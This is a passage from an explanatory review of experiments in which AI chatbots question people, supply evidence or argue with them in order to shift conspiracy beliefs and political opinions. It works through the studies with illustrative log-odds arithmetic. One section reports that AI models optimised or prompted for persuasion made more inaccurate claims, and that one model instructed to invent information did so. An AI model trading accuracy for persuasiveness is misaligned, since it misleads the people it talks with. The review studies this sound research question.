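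The third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events also showed no significant change in any group. Meyer and colleagues raise the possibility that reflection could strengthen these people's beliefs, but the increases in their data are too uncertain to show that it does. They measured this inclination by how far people agreed with four statements, such as that secret plots control much of our lives. Agreeing with any of the four raised a person's score, so the top third may include some people who agree with most survey statements and would agree again the second time. That might explain why people with high scores also tended to revise their beliefs about food less, which a conspiratorial worldview doesn't obviously explain.

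The people researchers most hoped to reach were the ones whose beliefs didn't change. Asking questions only works if the person already has some doubts to talk about, and these people may have had none.

### Asking for arguments and getting moderation

*Beyond argumentation* (2025), by the Stanford researcher Enríquez, reports two larger experiments that tested Socratic questioning on 5,000 participants. The experiments used deliberation.io, an open-source website for public discussion, where a chatbot asked people for arguments supporting their own position. This seems similar to a reasons prompt spread over several questions, yet people with extreme positions became more moderate.

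In the first experiment, on gun regulation based on mental health, Enríquez compared the Socratic chatbot with reflective writing, an AI that helped people regulate their emotions, and an AI that corrected their grammar. Extreme positions moderated significantly more after the Socratic dialogue. The second experiment compared the Socratic chatbot with grammar correction alone, on abortion, handguns and voter identification. Extreme participants again moderated, and they also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. The donations are useful evidence because people are less likely to give money just to please a researcher than to move a slider towards the middle.

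In *DELIBERATION.IO*, Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025) call the effects on people's positions "substantial and economically meaningful". They measured positions on a slider from −5 to 5, and their plot of the results extends to 0.4 standard deviations in each direction. Any effect within that range is less than medium-sized by the usual rule of thumb.

Enríquez analysed the text of the conversations and concluded that people moderated because they considered other perspectives more, rather than because their arguments improved. This could reconcile the result with Ben's arithmetic. Suppose the chatbot asks Ben for an argument, and he says that a nearby town did well after closing its centre to cars. While explaining what happened there, he remembers that the town has trams, and that his own older customers come by car. He has now recalled one reason for his view and two against it. If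 each carries a weight of 0.2 and he counts all three as new, his log-odds fall:

0.85 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.65

His confidence drops from 70% to about 66%, even though the chatbot asked only for reasons supporting his view. On this account, asking people for reasons entrenches their view when they think only of their own side, and moderates it when explaining a reason makes them think of the other side. Unlike a text box that collects one answer, a chatbot keeps asking, so someone who has used up the easy reasons may start to notice the exceptions.

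The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the moderation itself, because Enríquez randomized who got the chatbot but not what it led them to think about. People who were already wavering would be more likely to mention the other side and to moderate, even if mentioning it had no effect. A better test would randomly assign some people to a chatbot that asks how an opponent would reply, and others to one that asks only for more support for their own view and redirects them if they bring up the other side.

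The comparison group also leaves some doubt. People in the grammar group had to write something for the AI to correct, and writing down an opinion might strengthen it. Part of the difference between the groups could come from the grammar group becoming more entrenched, much as listing reasons may have produced the difference in donations in Fernbach and colleagues' third experiment. Adding a group that did nothing related to the issue would settle this.

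*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) lists "correlation neglect" among the obstacles to good public discussion. People who make this mistake treat overlapping sources as independent, and so become too confident. Ben's error of counting old reasons twice is similar. A chatbot that asks for supporting arguments seems likely to encourage Ben's error, so if people moderated their views anyway, something else in the conversation must have outweighed it.

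Moderation was strongest among people with low initial confidence, people who are easily swayed by political leaders, and people who rarely talk to supporters of the other party. The last group fits Enríquez's explanation, since the other side's arguments are more likely to be new to them. Low confidence fits too, as Fernbach and colleagues found that asking people for reasons lowered their sense of understanding mainly when they couldn't think of any. But people who readily follow leaders may also follow a chatbot. Questions can hint at the answer the questioner wants, and people alert to such hints may have taken these questions as a request to moderate their views.

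The effects were largest for abortion, where supporters of the two parties agreed most at the start. People with extreme positions may find it easier to move if there is an obvious compromise. Moving to a compromise doesn't make their position more accurate, since most questions about abortion law have no correct answer.

The effects persisted after a month in some cases but not others. They spread very little to issues the chatbot had not asked about, which is evidence against the kind of general doubt Meyers found after failed explanations. It doesn't rule out such doubt, because a person can become less certain about voter identification without changing their position on it.

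### Questions before a group discussion

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and MIT, has the most informative control group so far. Some participants spent seven minutes with a neutral chatbot, others answered the same kind of questions in writing, and a third group watched an irrelevant video. Everyone then joined a group of three to discuss work requirements for Medicaid, an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, or police use of live facial recognition. The final sample had 1,173 Americans in 391 groups.

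The chatbot asked people to state their view and to separate what they knew from what they were assuming. Unlike the chatbot on deliberation.io, it also directly asked them to imagine how an opponent might reason. It supplied no facts, and if someone asked for information, it suggested that they look it up themselves.

Li and colleagues asked people for their position before this reflection task, after it, and again after the group discussion. Opinions changed after the reflection among people who had talked with the chatbot, but only after the discussion in the other two groups. Since the written questions covered the same topics, the conversation itself seems to have made a difference, which Meyer and colleagues could not show with Chip.

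The timing also makes results measured straight after a chat harder to interpret. If Li and colleagues had stopped before the group discussion, they would have found that the chatbot changed opinions and the video did not. But people who watched the video changed their opinions later, during that discussion. Part of a Socratic chatbot's effect may be to bring forward a change that an ordinary conversation would have produced within the hour. The chatbot could matter more for someone who never has that conversation.

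The chatbot was mainly meant to improve the discussions, and it did. Li and colleagues scored each message on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. Groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups and 0.27 higher than the writing groups. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed. Written reflection improved messages only from people who felt best prepared.

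One weakness is that the same AI model, Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the messages. If people picked up phrasing from their chat, the model might have given their messages higher scores for resembling its own style. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement. That reduces the worry, but 108 messages must be a small share of what the 391 groups wrote.

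Dropout was less of a problem than when Voelkel and colleagues asked people to explain policies. Li and colleagues lost about a fifth of the 1,465 people they recruited, mostly before groups were formed. The losses did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so seven minutes of questions apparently made people no more likely to drop out than seven minutes of video.

Participants who had used the chatbot also reported more empathy for their opponents and a better understanding of their opponents' reasoning. These are self-ratings, and people may overrate how well they understand the other side, just as they overrate how well they understand zips. A stricter test would have participants write out the other side's case and have its supporters grade it.

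### Can questions make people humbler?

A chatbot could try to make people more willing to question all of their beliefs, instead of questioning one belief at a time. *Intellectual humility* is the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision, and psychologists mostly regard it as a stable trait. Mahjabin and Baten tried to raise it in a randomised experiment with 400 people (*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, 2026).

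Their AI did more than ask questions. It first taught people that humility involves knowing the limits of their knowledge, being open to opposing views, and revising beliefs when the evidence changes. People then applied these ideas to scenarios, evaluated them, and invented their own situations in which humility would help. At every stage, the AI gave brief guidance and asked a Socratic question about the person's last answer. The control group had an equally long conversation about something else.

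Everyone rated their own humility on a six-item questionnaire, scored out of 7, before and after the conversation. The average rose by 0.26 points in the treatment group and 0.07 in the control group, so the dialogue accounts for about 0.19 points. Mahjabin and Baten report this as an effect size of 0.46, which would be close to medium. But they divided by the spread of people's *changes*, which is narrow because most people gave nearly the same answers twice. Dividing by the spread of the original scores, 0.76 points, gives about 0.25.

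Two weeks later, the difference was still 0.19 points among the roughly 350 people who answered again. This is unusual because most attempts to make people humbler wear off or apply only to one topic.

Mahjabin and Baten also counted how many people had changed by more than the questionnaire's own unreliability would explain. The questionnaire's reliability was 0.864, so the standard error of the difference between two scores was:

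0.763 × √(2 × (1 − 0.864)) ≈ 0.40

A change had to exceed 1.96 times this, or about 0.78 points, to count. By that standard, 14.5% of the treatment group improved, against 4.5% of the control group, so the dialogue produced a clear improvement in about one person in ten. The effect did not differ detectably between Democrats, Republicans and independents.

None of this shows that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. The AI explained what an intellectually humble person does, and people then answered a questionnaire about whether they do it. Someone who had learned the lesson would know which answers sounded best, and could still remember them two weeks later. Mahjabin and Baten cite earlier research showing that humbler people tend to make better judgements and forecasts, but that doesn't mean raising someone's score improves their judgement. Good forecasters may be humbler because they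 have had more practice at finding out they were wrong.

Even a real increase in humility could mean either that Anna is correcting her mistakes or that she doubts all her beliefs more. In the second case, she might give up her false belief about the Great Wall more easily, but a confident stranger might also talk her out of her true belief about the tides. A humility questionnaire can't distinguish the two cases.

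A chatbot that teaches people to recognise bad arguments might do more for accuracy, because a fallacy is a definite mistake. In *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a tutor using statements from American presidential debates. It identifies which part of a person's argument is missing. If there is no evidence, it asks for some, and if nothing connects the evidence to the claim, it challenges the assumption. If the argument is complete but still flawed, the tutor refutes it instead of asking another question, so it is not a question-only AI either.

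Twenty people each debated with this tutor and with an ordinary chatbot, and rated the tutor more helpful for understanding fallacies (4.15 against 3.35 out of 5). They were not tested on what they had learned. Shi and colleagues had deliberately chosen two statements that participants had judged logically valid, so they could easily have checked whether the tutor changed that judgement by asking for it again after the debate.

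## Do facts from an AI change minds more than questions?

Chatting with an AI that gives evidence can lower belief in a conspiracy theory by about 13 points more on a 100-point scale than an unrelated chat does. Most of that effect disappears when researchers forbid the AI to use evidence or reasoning. Chip, which only asked questions, did no better than a text box. But no published trial seems to have randomly assigned people with the same false belief to either an AI that only asks questions or one that gives evidence, so the support for facts over questions comes from experiments that each tested only part of the comparison.

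### Taking the facts away

*Just the Facts* follows a 2024 paper in *Science* in which the same researchers first reported on an evidence-giving AI. The earlier paper used much the same method. The AI's effect on belief was 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other, and it had not noticeably faded two months later. Stasielowicz's average effect for attempts to weaken conspiracy beliefs was 0.16.

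Costello and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to find out why the effect was so large. The evidence might have persuaded people, but so might the AI's apparent neutrality, its friendly manner or the length of its replies. The drop in belief might also have come from how the researchers measured it. In the first experiment, 1,290 Americans had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 about a theory they rated at 81.8 on average. Each person got one of eight versions of the conversation.

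| Version of the dialogue | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Rated statement left out the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Belief rated before participants gave their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
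| AI forbidden to use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the AI without evidence or reasoning was clearly worse at changing minds than the standard one. Among people who began above 50, the midpoint of the scale, 16.5% ended below 50 after the standard dialogue and 5.7% after the dialogue without evidence.

Even the 3.8-point drop may overstate the effect of the AI without evidence, because this experiment had no control group. If ratings would have fallen by 1.4 points anyway, as they did in the second experiment's control group, the standard dialogue lowered belief by about 9.5 points and the one without evidence by about 2.4, or a quarter as much.

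The other versions produced similar results, but the groups were only large enough to reliably detect differences of about six or seven points from the standard dialogue, which is more than half of that dialogue's effect. The AI's apparent neutrality could still account for a few points of the effect.

The debate version bears on street epistemologists' worry that contradicting people starts a quarrel. Participants read beforehand that they would debate the AI and that each side would try to persuade the other. Their belief fell about as much as in the standard version. But the researchers changed only this introduction, not the AI's instructions, so participants expected an argument and got the same polite chatbot as everyone else. A combative AI might be less persuasive.

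### Stories are not questions

The version without evidence was not a test of Socratic questioning, in which the questioner asks for reasons and withholds their own verdict. The AI's prompt instead forbade "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations" and any other strategy based on reasons, and it instructed the AI to make clear that it believed the theory was false.

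The AI mostly told stories, drew analogies and appealed to feelings. It compared theories about President Kennedy's assassination to a game of telephone, in which a story grows as people pass it on. It asked someone who believed the American government had organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 to imagine the heartache of the bereaved families. That person's belief rating was 60 both before and after the conversation. The experiment suggests that evidence and reasoning change minds more than stories and sympathy do.

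Costello and colleagues also had an AI model rate the first message in each conversation on 16 strategies, one of which was Socratic questioning. They then grouped strategies that tended to occur together. Each standard deviation increase in the use of facts and evidence was associated with a further 4.85-point fall in belief. The use of the group that included Socratic questioning was not associated with a change in belief.

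The way the strategies were grouped makes it hard to tell whether this is evidence against questioning. Socratic questioning was grouped with building rapport and finding common ground, though it was only loosely related to them. Encouraging people to question the logic and sources behind their beliefs, which is most of what a street epistemologist does, was grouped with facts and evidence. The researchers also did not randomly assign the strategies within each version, so the AI may have chosen different ones for people who were already easier or harder to persuade.

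Their analysis of individual claims is more suggestive. In the first experiment, the standard dialogue contained about 26 factual claims, almost half of them specific and checkable, such as that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod to hold it out. The dialogue without evidence contained about seven claims, of which on average fewer than one was specific and checkable. Yet across all the conversations in both experiments, beliefs didn't fall further when the AI made more specific claims.

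Belief fell more when the AI used a larger share of another kind of claim, which worked out what would follow if the theory were true. For instance, thousands of people would have had to keep a faked Moon landing secret for over 50 years. A share ten percentage points higher went with a further 1.5-point fall in belief. A question-only AI might prompt some of the same reasoning by asking how many people worked on the Moon landing and how many of them would have had to know, as long as the believer has a rough idea of the answers. But the link between these claims and belief is only a correlation, and it was weaker when the researchers counted the claims instead of using their share.

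### Which believers changed their minds?

Costello and colleagues' second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, with 903 participants. Among people who began above 50, 23% ended below it after the standard dialogue, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

Strong believers changed about as much as weaker ones. The estimated effect was 14.1 points for someone whose starting belief was one standard deviation below average and 12.3 for someone one standard deviation above, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in the study rated their theory at 50 or more at the start, so even the weaker believers leaned towards it or were undecided.

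The dialogue probably had less effect on people to whom the theory mattered more. Belief fell by 9.8 points among those who called the theory very or extremely important to their view of the world, and by 14.7 points among everyone else. This pattern wasn't statistically significant in the second experiment (*p* = .11), but it was in one of the 2024 experiments. Even so, 9.8 points is a large change. In Meyer and colleagues' experiment with Chip, people who said it was extremely important to be right did not change significantly after any of the reflection tasks. The two studies asked about importance in different ways, but evidence may change the minds of some committed people when reflection doesn't.

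Trust in AI had a clearer effect. Costello and colleagues combined their second experiment with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people. The dialogue lowered belief by 10.7 points among people with fairly low trust in AI and by 17.4 among those with fairly high trust. But people apparently don't need to regard the AI as a neutral machine. In an experiment by Boissin and colleagues that the paper cites, participants who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much.

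Even people whose friends and family mostly believed the theory lowered their belief by 7.3 points more than similar people in the control group. Having heard many counterarguments before made no detectable difference. This is a little surprising if new information is what changes minds, but people may have heard many general objections without hearing an answer to their own reasons.

Before the dialogue, participants also rated how much they agreed that they had seriously considered whether their belief might be wrong, which is closer to what a Socratic chatbot tries to bring about. The evidence lowered belief by 8.4 points among those who strongly disagreed and by 16.7 among those who strongly agreed. If having doubted a belief made people more receptive to evidence, a chatbot could ask about doubts first and then supply facts. But after the researchers corrected for the number of questions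 they had tested, the difference could easily have been due to chance. People who examine their beliefs unprompted may also differ from those who do so because a chatbot asks. And in Humiston's experiment, explaining a policy first made people harder to persuade.

Some of the theories were not clearly false, and comparing them with the false ones gives a rough way to tell correction from general doubt. Costello and colleagues used an AI model with web search to judge each theory, and it labelled about 70% of those in the first experiment false or mostly false. After the standard dialogue, belief in these fell by 13.4 points, compared with 11.0 for all theories. That implies a fall of only about 5 points for the rest, which were partly true, plausible or too vague to check. When the AI was told to inform instead of persuade, belief fell by 15.3 points for the false or mostly false theories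 and 11.6 overall, which implies a fall of about 3 for the rest.

The estimates for the rest are imprecise because they come from roughly 100 and 40 people. But they suggest that the AI was correcting beliefs more than spreading doubt, and that an AI trying to give an accurate account may distinguish true beliefs from false ones at least as well as an AI trying to win the argument. Having people discuss beliefs chosen because they were true would have been a much better test, but nobody in the study did this.

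### Asking before telling

An AI that gives evidence also depends on questions. Before the conversation, participants in the standard version described their theory and why they found it convincing. They then answered a further question about the evidence, events or personal experiences behind it, and rated their belief only afterwards. Because the further question asked for reasons, it could have strengthened the belief, or exposed how little supported it, before the AI had said anything.

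To test this, Costello and colleagues had 137 people rate their belief before answering the further question. Their ratings averaged 82.5, compared with 80.5 among the 333 people in the standard version, who rated their belief afterwards. The difference was not significant (*p* = .18). The 95% confidence interval for the effect of giving the evidence ranged from a 5-point drop in ratings to a 1-point rise.

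Ben's mistake of counting old reasons twice would have had a larger effect. If someone at 82.5% recalls three reasons worth 0.2 each and treats them all as new, their confidence rises to about 90%:

ln(0.825 / 0.175) + 3 × 0.2 ≈ 2.15

The average participant clearly did not do this. But everyone had already given some reasons in their first answer, so any strengthening may have happened before either group rated anything. The two groups also rated slightly different statements, because the AI that summarised their beliefs had less text for one group.

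In the second experiment, 364 people received a single message from the AI instead of a conversation. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after the full dialogue. After subtracting the control group's 1.4 points from both, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect:

(11.8 − 1.4) / (14.6 − 1.4) ≈ 0.79

The AI wrote each message in response to that person's own reasons, so even in this shortest version, people explained what they believed and why before the AI told them anything. No group read a general fact sheet about their theory, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect depended on asking first.

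### Facts and political opinions

Conspiracy theories may be unusually easy to weaken with facts, because they make definite claims about events. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested political opinions on a far larger scale, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 issues. The AI tried to persuade people to take an assigned side on an issue. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Most of the issues had no correct answer, so the results measure how far the AI changed people's opinions, not whether it corrected false beliefs.

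Each conversation used one of eight prompts. With the basic prompt, an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, the AI moved opinions by 8.3 points on average. With the information prompt, an instruction to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6. Averaged across the experiments, the difference was 2.29 points (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75). The next-best prompt moved opinions only 1.37 points more than the basic one.

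Another prompt imitated deep canvassing, a method that human campaigners use on doorsteps. The AI had to draw out and listen to the person's views before giving its own arguments. This was the closest thing in the study to Socratic questioning, and it did significantly worse than the basic prompt. A prompt that told the AI to appeal to the person's moral values also did significantly worse.

The deep-canvassing prompt ended with the AI arguing its case, so the result doesn't show what questions would do alone. The prompt may have failed mainly because asking questions took up time that the AI could have spent on evidence. Conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, and the prompts that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade people more. Each additional claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. The correlation was 0.76, but it is very uncertain because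 there were only eight prompts, and the interval ran from 0.05 to 0.99.

Costello and colleagues found no such benefit from additional specific claims, and no detectable harm from halving the length of the AI's replies. One explanation is that a conspiracy theory can depend on a single supposed fact. Someone who thinks the Apollo flag was waving in the wind may need to hear only about the rod that held it out. An opinion about taxes or immigration depends on many considerations, so each new one can shift it a little. The studies also made different comparisons. Hackenburg and colleagues compared randomly assigned prompts, whereas Costello and colleagues compared individual conversations, in which an AI may have produced more facts because the person was resisting.

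In both studies, removing or neglecting facts made the AI less persuasive. Costello and colleagues also cite Lin and colleagues, who found that AI canvassers in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland became much less persuasive when they couldn't use factual claims.

### How much does the conversation add?

The two studies seem to disagree about the value of dialogue. Costello and colleagues concluded that most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs did not require a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a static message when GPT-4o produced both, and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5.

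Much of the disagreement disappears when the results are in the same units. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a message, so the message had 1 / 1.41, or 71%, of the conversation's effect. For GPT-4.5, the figure was 66%. The single message about conspiracy theories had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with an uncertainty interval of 58% to 101%. Both of Hackenburg and colleagues' figures fall inside that interval, so the studies could be measuring the same advantage.

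If there is a real difference, message length might explain it, because a long message leaves less for the rest of a conversation to add. Hackenburg and colleagues used 200-word messages. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, the first message in the standard dialogue averaged 445 words. In their second, the single messages contained about 19 factual claims each.

Tailoring is another possibility, since the single messages about conspiracy theories answered each person's own reasons. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models personal information, such as a person's initial opinion and explanation for it, persuasion increased by only 0.43 points on average. This may understate the value of tailoring, because an AI without that information can still learn what people think during the conversation.

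A single message also has the practical advantage that fewer people drop out. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 5.1% of people dropped out after starting the dialogue, compared with 0.8% of those who received one message. Counting the dropouts' beliefs as unchanged barely affected the results, but far more people would probably leave a long conversation outside an experiment.

Changes in political opinion also faded more than changes in conspiracy beliefs. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the shift in their political opinions remained, whereas the reduction in conspiracy beliefs in the 2024 study lasted two months with little change. This may be because people hear new arguments about politics all the time but rarely hear more about a conspiracy claim such as the one about the Apollo flag.

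### More persuasive and less accurate

An AI's claims are useful for correction only if they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations from 0 to 100. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages (correlation of 0.84). It scored 81% of the claims above 50, the researchers' threshold for accuracy.

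The methods that made the AI more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. The information prompt also lowered GPT-4.5's share of accurate claims, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. An AI instructed to supply a lot of evidence apparently starts to run out of good evidence and adds inaccurate claims.

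Training for persuasion also reduced accuracy, but by less. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's mind most, and had the chatbot send that one. With open models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. When they combined the most persuasive methods, opinions shifted by 15.9 points, but nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

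The falsehoods don't seem to have been what persuaded people. In one version, the researchers told a model to make up information. It made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than a model given the ordinary information prompt, and if anything slightly less. Across all the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A developer could therefore try to remove the errors while keeping the persuasive effect of evidence.

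### When a question replaces the answer

A few experiments have compared questions with direct statements, though not in conversations about beliefs people already held. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, asked 98 people to judge whether 40 factual claims were true or false. After a first guess, participants could ask for advice in one of eight styles. The researchers wrote all the advice beforehand, and participants could not reply to it.

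Direct advice stated the most relevant evidence, while Socratic advice asked about something missing. For the claim that Phil Knight created the sportswear company ASICS, the Socratic question was "How are Nike and ASICS connected?" It helps people who know that Knight co-founded Nike, but hardly anyone else.

People changed their answers 79.8% of the time after direct advice and 62.8% of the time after Socratic questions, the lowest rate for any style. Direct advice significantly improved accuracy, but Socratic questions did not (*p* = .57). People also took about 18 seconds longer per claim with the questions.

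The paper is inconsistent about what happened when people did change their answers after a Socratic question. The text gives 6.7% as the share who ended up with wrong answers. The caption to the chart describes the same figure as the net share of changes towards the correct answer, meaning changes towards it minus changes away from it. The caption is more likely to be right. On its definition, the average across all styles was 33.1%. People asked for advice on 77.1% of the claims and changed their answers in 71.5% of those cases, so accuracy should have risen by about 18 percentage points:

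0.771 × 0.715 × 0.331 ≈ 0.18

The actual rise was 16 points, from 56% to 72%, which is reasonably close. If the caption is right, about 53% of the changes after a Socratic question were towards the correct answer and 47% were away from it. After direct advice, the split was about 78% to 22%.

Yet confidence rose after every style of advice, including Socratic questions. People often switched sides, but they were hardly more likely to be right. A researcher who measured only how many people reconsidered might have called the result a success.

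The study has serious limits as a test of Socratic questioning. Each style used a different set of five claims, so the Socratic set may have been harder. A single question with no follow-up is also very different from a dialogue. People were guessing about trivia, so they had little reason to defend their answers. Sabouri and colleagues describe the work as exploratory.

An earlier experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), found that people who received questions from an AI system recognised flawed statements better than people who received explanations or no feedback. The 204 participants judged whether statements on socially divisive subjects were logically valid. The AI system was always correct, and its questions contained the same kind of information as its explanations.

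The two tasks differ in what people needed to know. Readers can find a gap in an argument by rereading the text once a question draws their attention to it, much as Meno's slave could count the halves of the squares once Socrates had drawn the diagonal. They can't find out who founded ASICS by rereading a claim about the company. Danry and colleagues' questions also came from a system that had already identified the flaw, so they gave readers much of the information an explanation would have. Their result favours questions as a way to present information the AI already has, which is different from an AI that only asks questions and leaves people to rely on their own knowledge.

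### The comparison nobody has made

The closest thing to a direct comparison is between Chip and the evidence-giving AI. Chip's advantage over listing doubts about a food claim was at most about 4 points out of 100, based on the upper end of its confidence interval, whereas Costello and colleagues' dialogue lowered belief by 13 points more than an unrelated chat did.

The gap is large, but Chip's comparison group had also reflected on a belief, the two studies chose their conspiracy theories differently, and Chip used an older model than GPT-5.2. These differences could plausibly explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

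A proper trial would assign people who hold the same theories to an AI that only asks questions, one that gives evidence, one that asks questions and then gives evidence, or one that chats about something else. Either all of these AIs or none should interview people first, because answering those questions might change their beliefs. Each person should also discuss a true belief with their assigned AI. Costello and colleagues' second experiment had about 350 people in each of its two treatment groups and could reliably detect a difference of 4.6 points between them. A trial of that size could show whether questions change beliefs nearly as much as evidence does.

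## Does it matter which side people argue, or how they are treated?

People often start defending their beliefs when they hear them challenged. One old idea for avoiding this is to have people argue against their own view, so that nobody else is attacking it. Another is to question them without judging their answers, so that they feel no need to defend themselves. Both have done worse in recent experiments than their supporters expected. In a 2026 experiment, people who defended their own side against an AI softened their views more than people who argued against themselves. In a 2025 field experiment, good listening improved people's opinion of the person trying to persuade them but did not make that person more persuasive.

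### Arguing against your own view

Self-persuasion is a change of mind caused by arguments a person produces themselves. For example, Ben, who thinks closing the city centre to cars would help its shops, might have to write a speech arguing that it wouldn't. He would probably choose objections he finds hard to answer, and he couldn't dismiss them as motorists' propaganda because he thought of them himself.

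Greenwald (1969) found in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* that just expecting to argue the other side can make people fairer. In the main experiment, 50 students at Ohio State University said whether a college education should be general or prepare people for a particular career. Greenwald then assigned each student a side to support in writing, regardless of their own view. Before writing, they judged whether ten arguments, five for each side, were valid. Scores could range from −10, if every judgement favoured general education, to +10, if every one favoured specialised education.

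Among students who expected to defend their own view, the average scores of the two camps were 7.95 points apart. Among those who expected to argue against it, the gap was 1.70 points, small enough to be due to chance. Both groups had been told to judge the arguments on their merits.

Being assigned a side to argue affected students' opinions, even though the session ended before anyone wrote an essay. On a scale from 0 to 20, supporters of general education finished 3.3 points closer to the other side if they had expected to argue for it than if they had expected to defend their own. For supporters of specialised education, the difference was 1.0 point. The students had only picked a side at the start, not rated their opinions, so this comparison can't show whether expecting to argue for the other side moved them toward it or expecting to defend their own side strengthened their original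 view.

Following the consider-the-opposite instruction takes less work than writing an essay. People judging something think about how it would look if the opposite were true. For example, a supporter of the death penalty who finds a flaw in a study against it could ask herself whether the same flaw would have bothered her in a study that supported her view.

Two of the researchers behind the 1979 death-penalty experiment later tested this idea with a new colleague. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants in total, one on how people judge new evidence on social issues and the other on how they test their first impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were explicitly told to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility easier to notice. Both methods reduced bias more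 than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which may be because people who hear that request think they are already being fair. A similar request did not stop Taber and Lodge's students from favouring their own side's arguments.

Judging evidence more evenly doesn't guarantee a more accurate belief. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (2024) describes two ways the instruction might work. People might settle between their first judgement and its opposite, or they might become less certain and move to the middle of the scale. Either would moderate their beliefs, and could lower Anna's confidence about the tides as much as about the Great Wall.

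The instruction doesn't always work, either. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) used it against anchoring, the pull of a piece of information on later judgements. Among participants with a high anchor, considering the opposite lowered their average rating of a supplier on cost from 6.21 to 5.75, and their stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5% to 68.2%. It didn't significantly change their rating of the supplier's service. The first two results are significant only on a one-sided test, which tests only for a change in the predicted direction. On the usual two-sided test, their *p*-values would be about .05 and .08.

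Ben may be less likely to change his mind about the car ban if a chatbot asks him to imagine a real opponent and argue as that person would. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,734 people in total, in which taking an opponent's perspective made people less open to the opposing view and reduced the change in their attitudes. According to a summary by the Institute for Public Relations, people who do this think of arguments that appeal to the opponent's values instead of their own. Ben might write that the state has no right to tell people where to drive, which he doesn't believe. People's attitudes changed more when they imagined someone who shared their values but disagreed about the policy. A chatbot could therefore ask Ben why someone who cares about small shops as much as he does might oppose the ban.

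Arguing against yourself is also hard work, and reading ready-made arguments may work as well. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (2023) studied people who had read about a research study and then learned that it was invented. Some had to write at least three arguments for the opposite conclusion, with one example as a guide. Others received three such arguments and time to consider them. The paper recommends giving people the arguments, along with training them to recognise the bias.

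### Defending a view against an AI

Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested self-persuasion in conversations with a chatbot. They recruited 527 American Democrats and Republicans, and 469 of them talked with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Participants imagined that an outspoken acquaintance at a party gave an opinion on an issue such as postal voting, and they had to argue the opposite side. Some therefore had to defend their own view, while others had to argue against it. The conversations typically lasted about 16 minutes. Two weeks later, 350 people returned and did the same task on a new topic.

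Zhu and colleagues found that, in conversations with an AI, people who defended their own side moved further towards the other side's position than people who argued against themselves (*d* = 0.20). The gap between how they rated people who agreed with them and people who didn't also narrowed more (*d* = 0.21). Both differences are small. The researchers had expected the opposite, because classroom experiments had suggested that students should argue against their own position.

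The two groups also heard different arguments, because the AI always took the side opposite to the one it had asked the person to argue. People defending their own view heard the case against it, while those arguing against their own view heard the AI defend it.

Ben's arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose he defends the car ban and counts his three old reasons again, while the AI gives him four objections he had never considered. If each point weighs 0.2, his confidence falls from 70% to about 66%:

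0.85 + 3 × 0.2 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.65

Now suppose he argues against the ban. He counts his two old doubts again, but the AI gives him four new reasons to support it, and his confidence rises to about 78%:

0.85 − 2 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.25

The numbers are invented, but in both cases the AI's arguments outweigh Ben's own.

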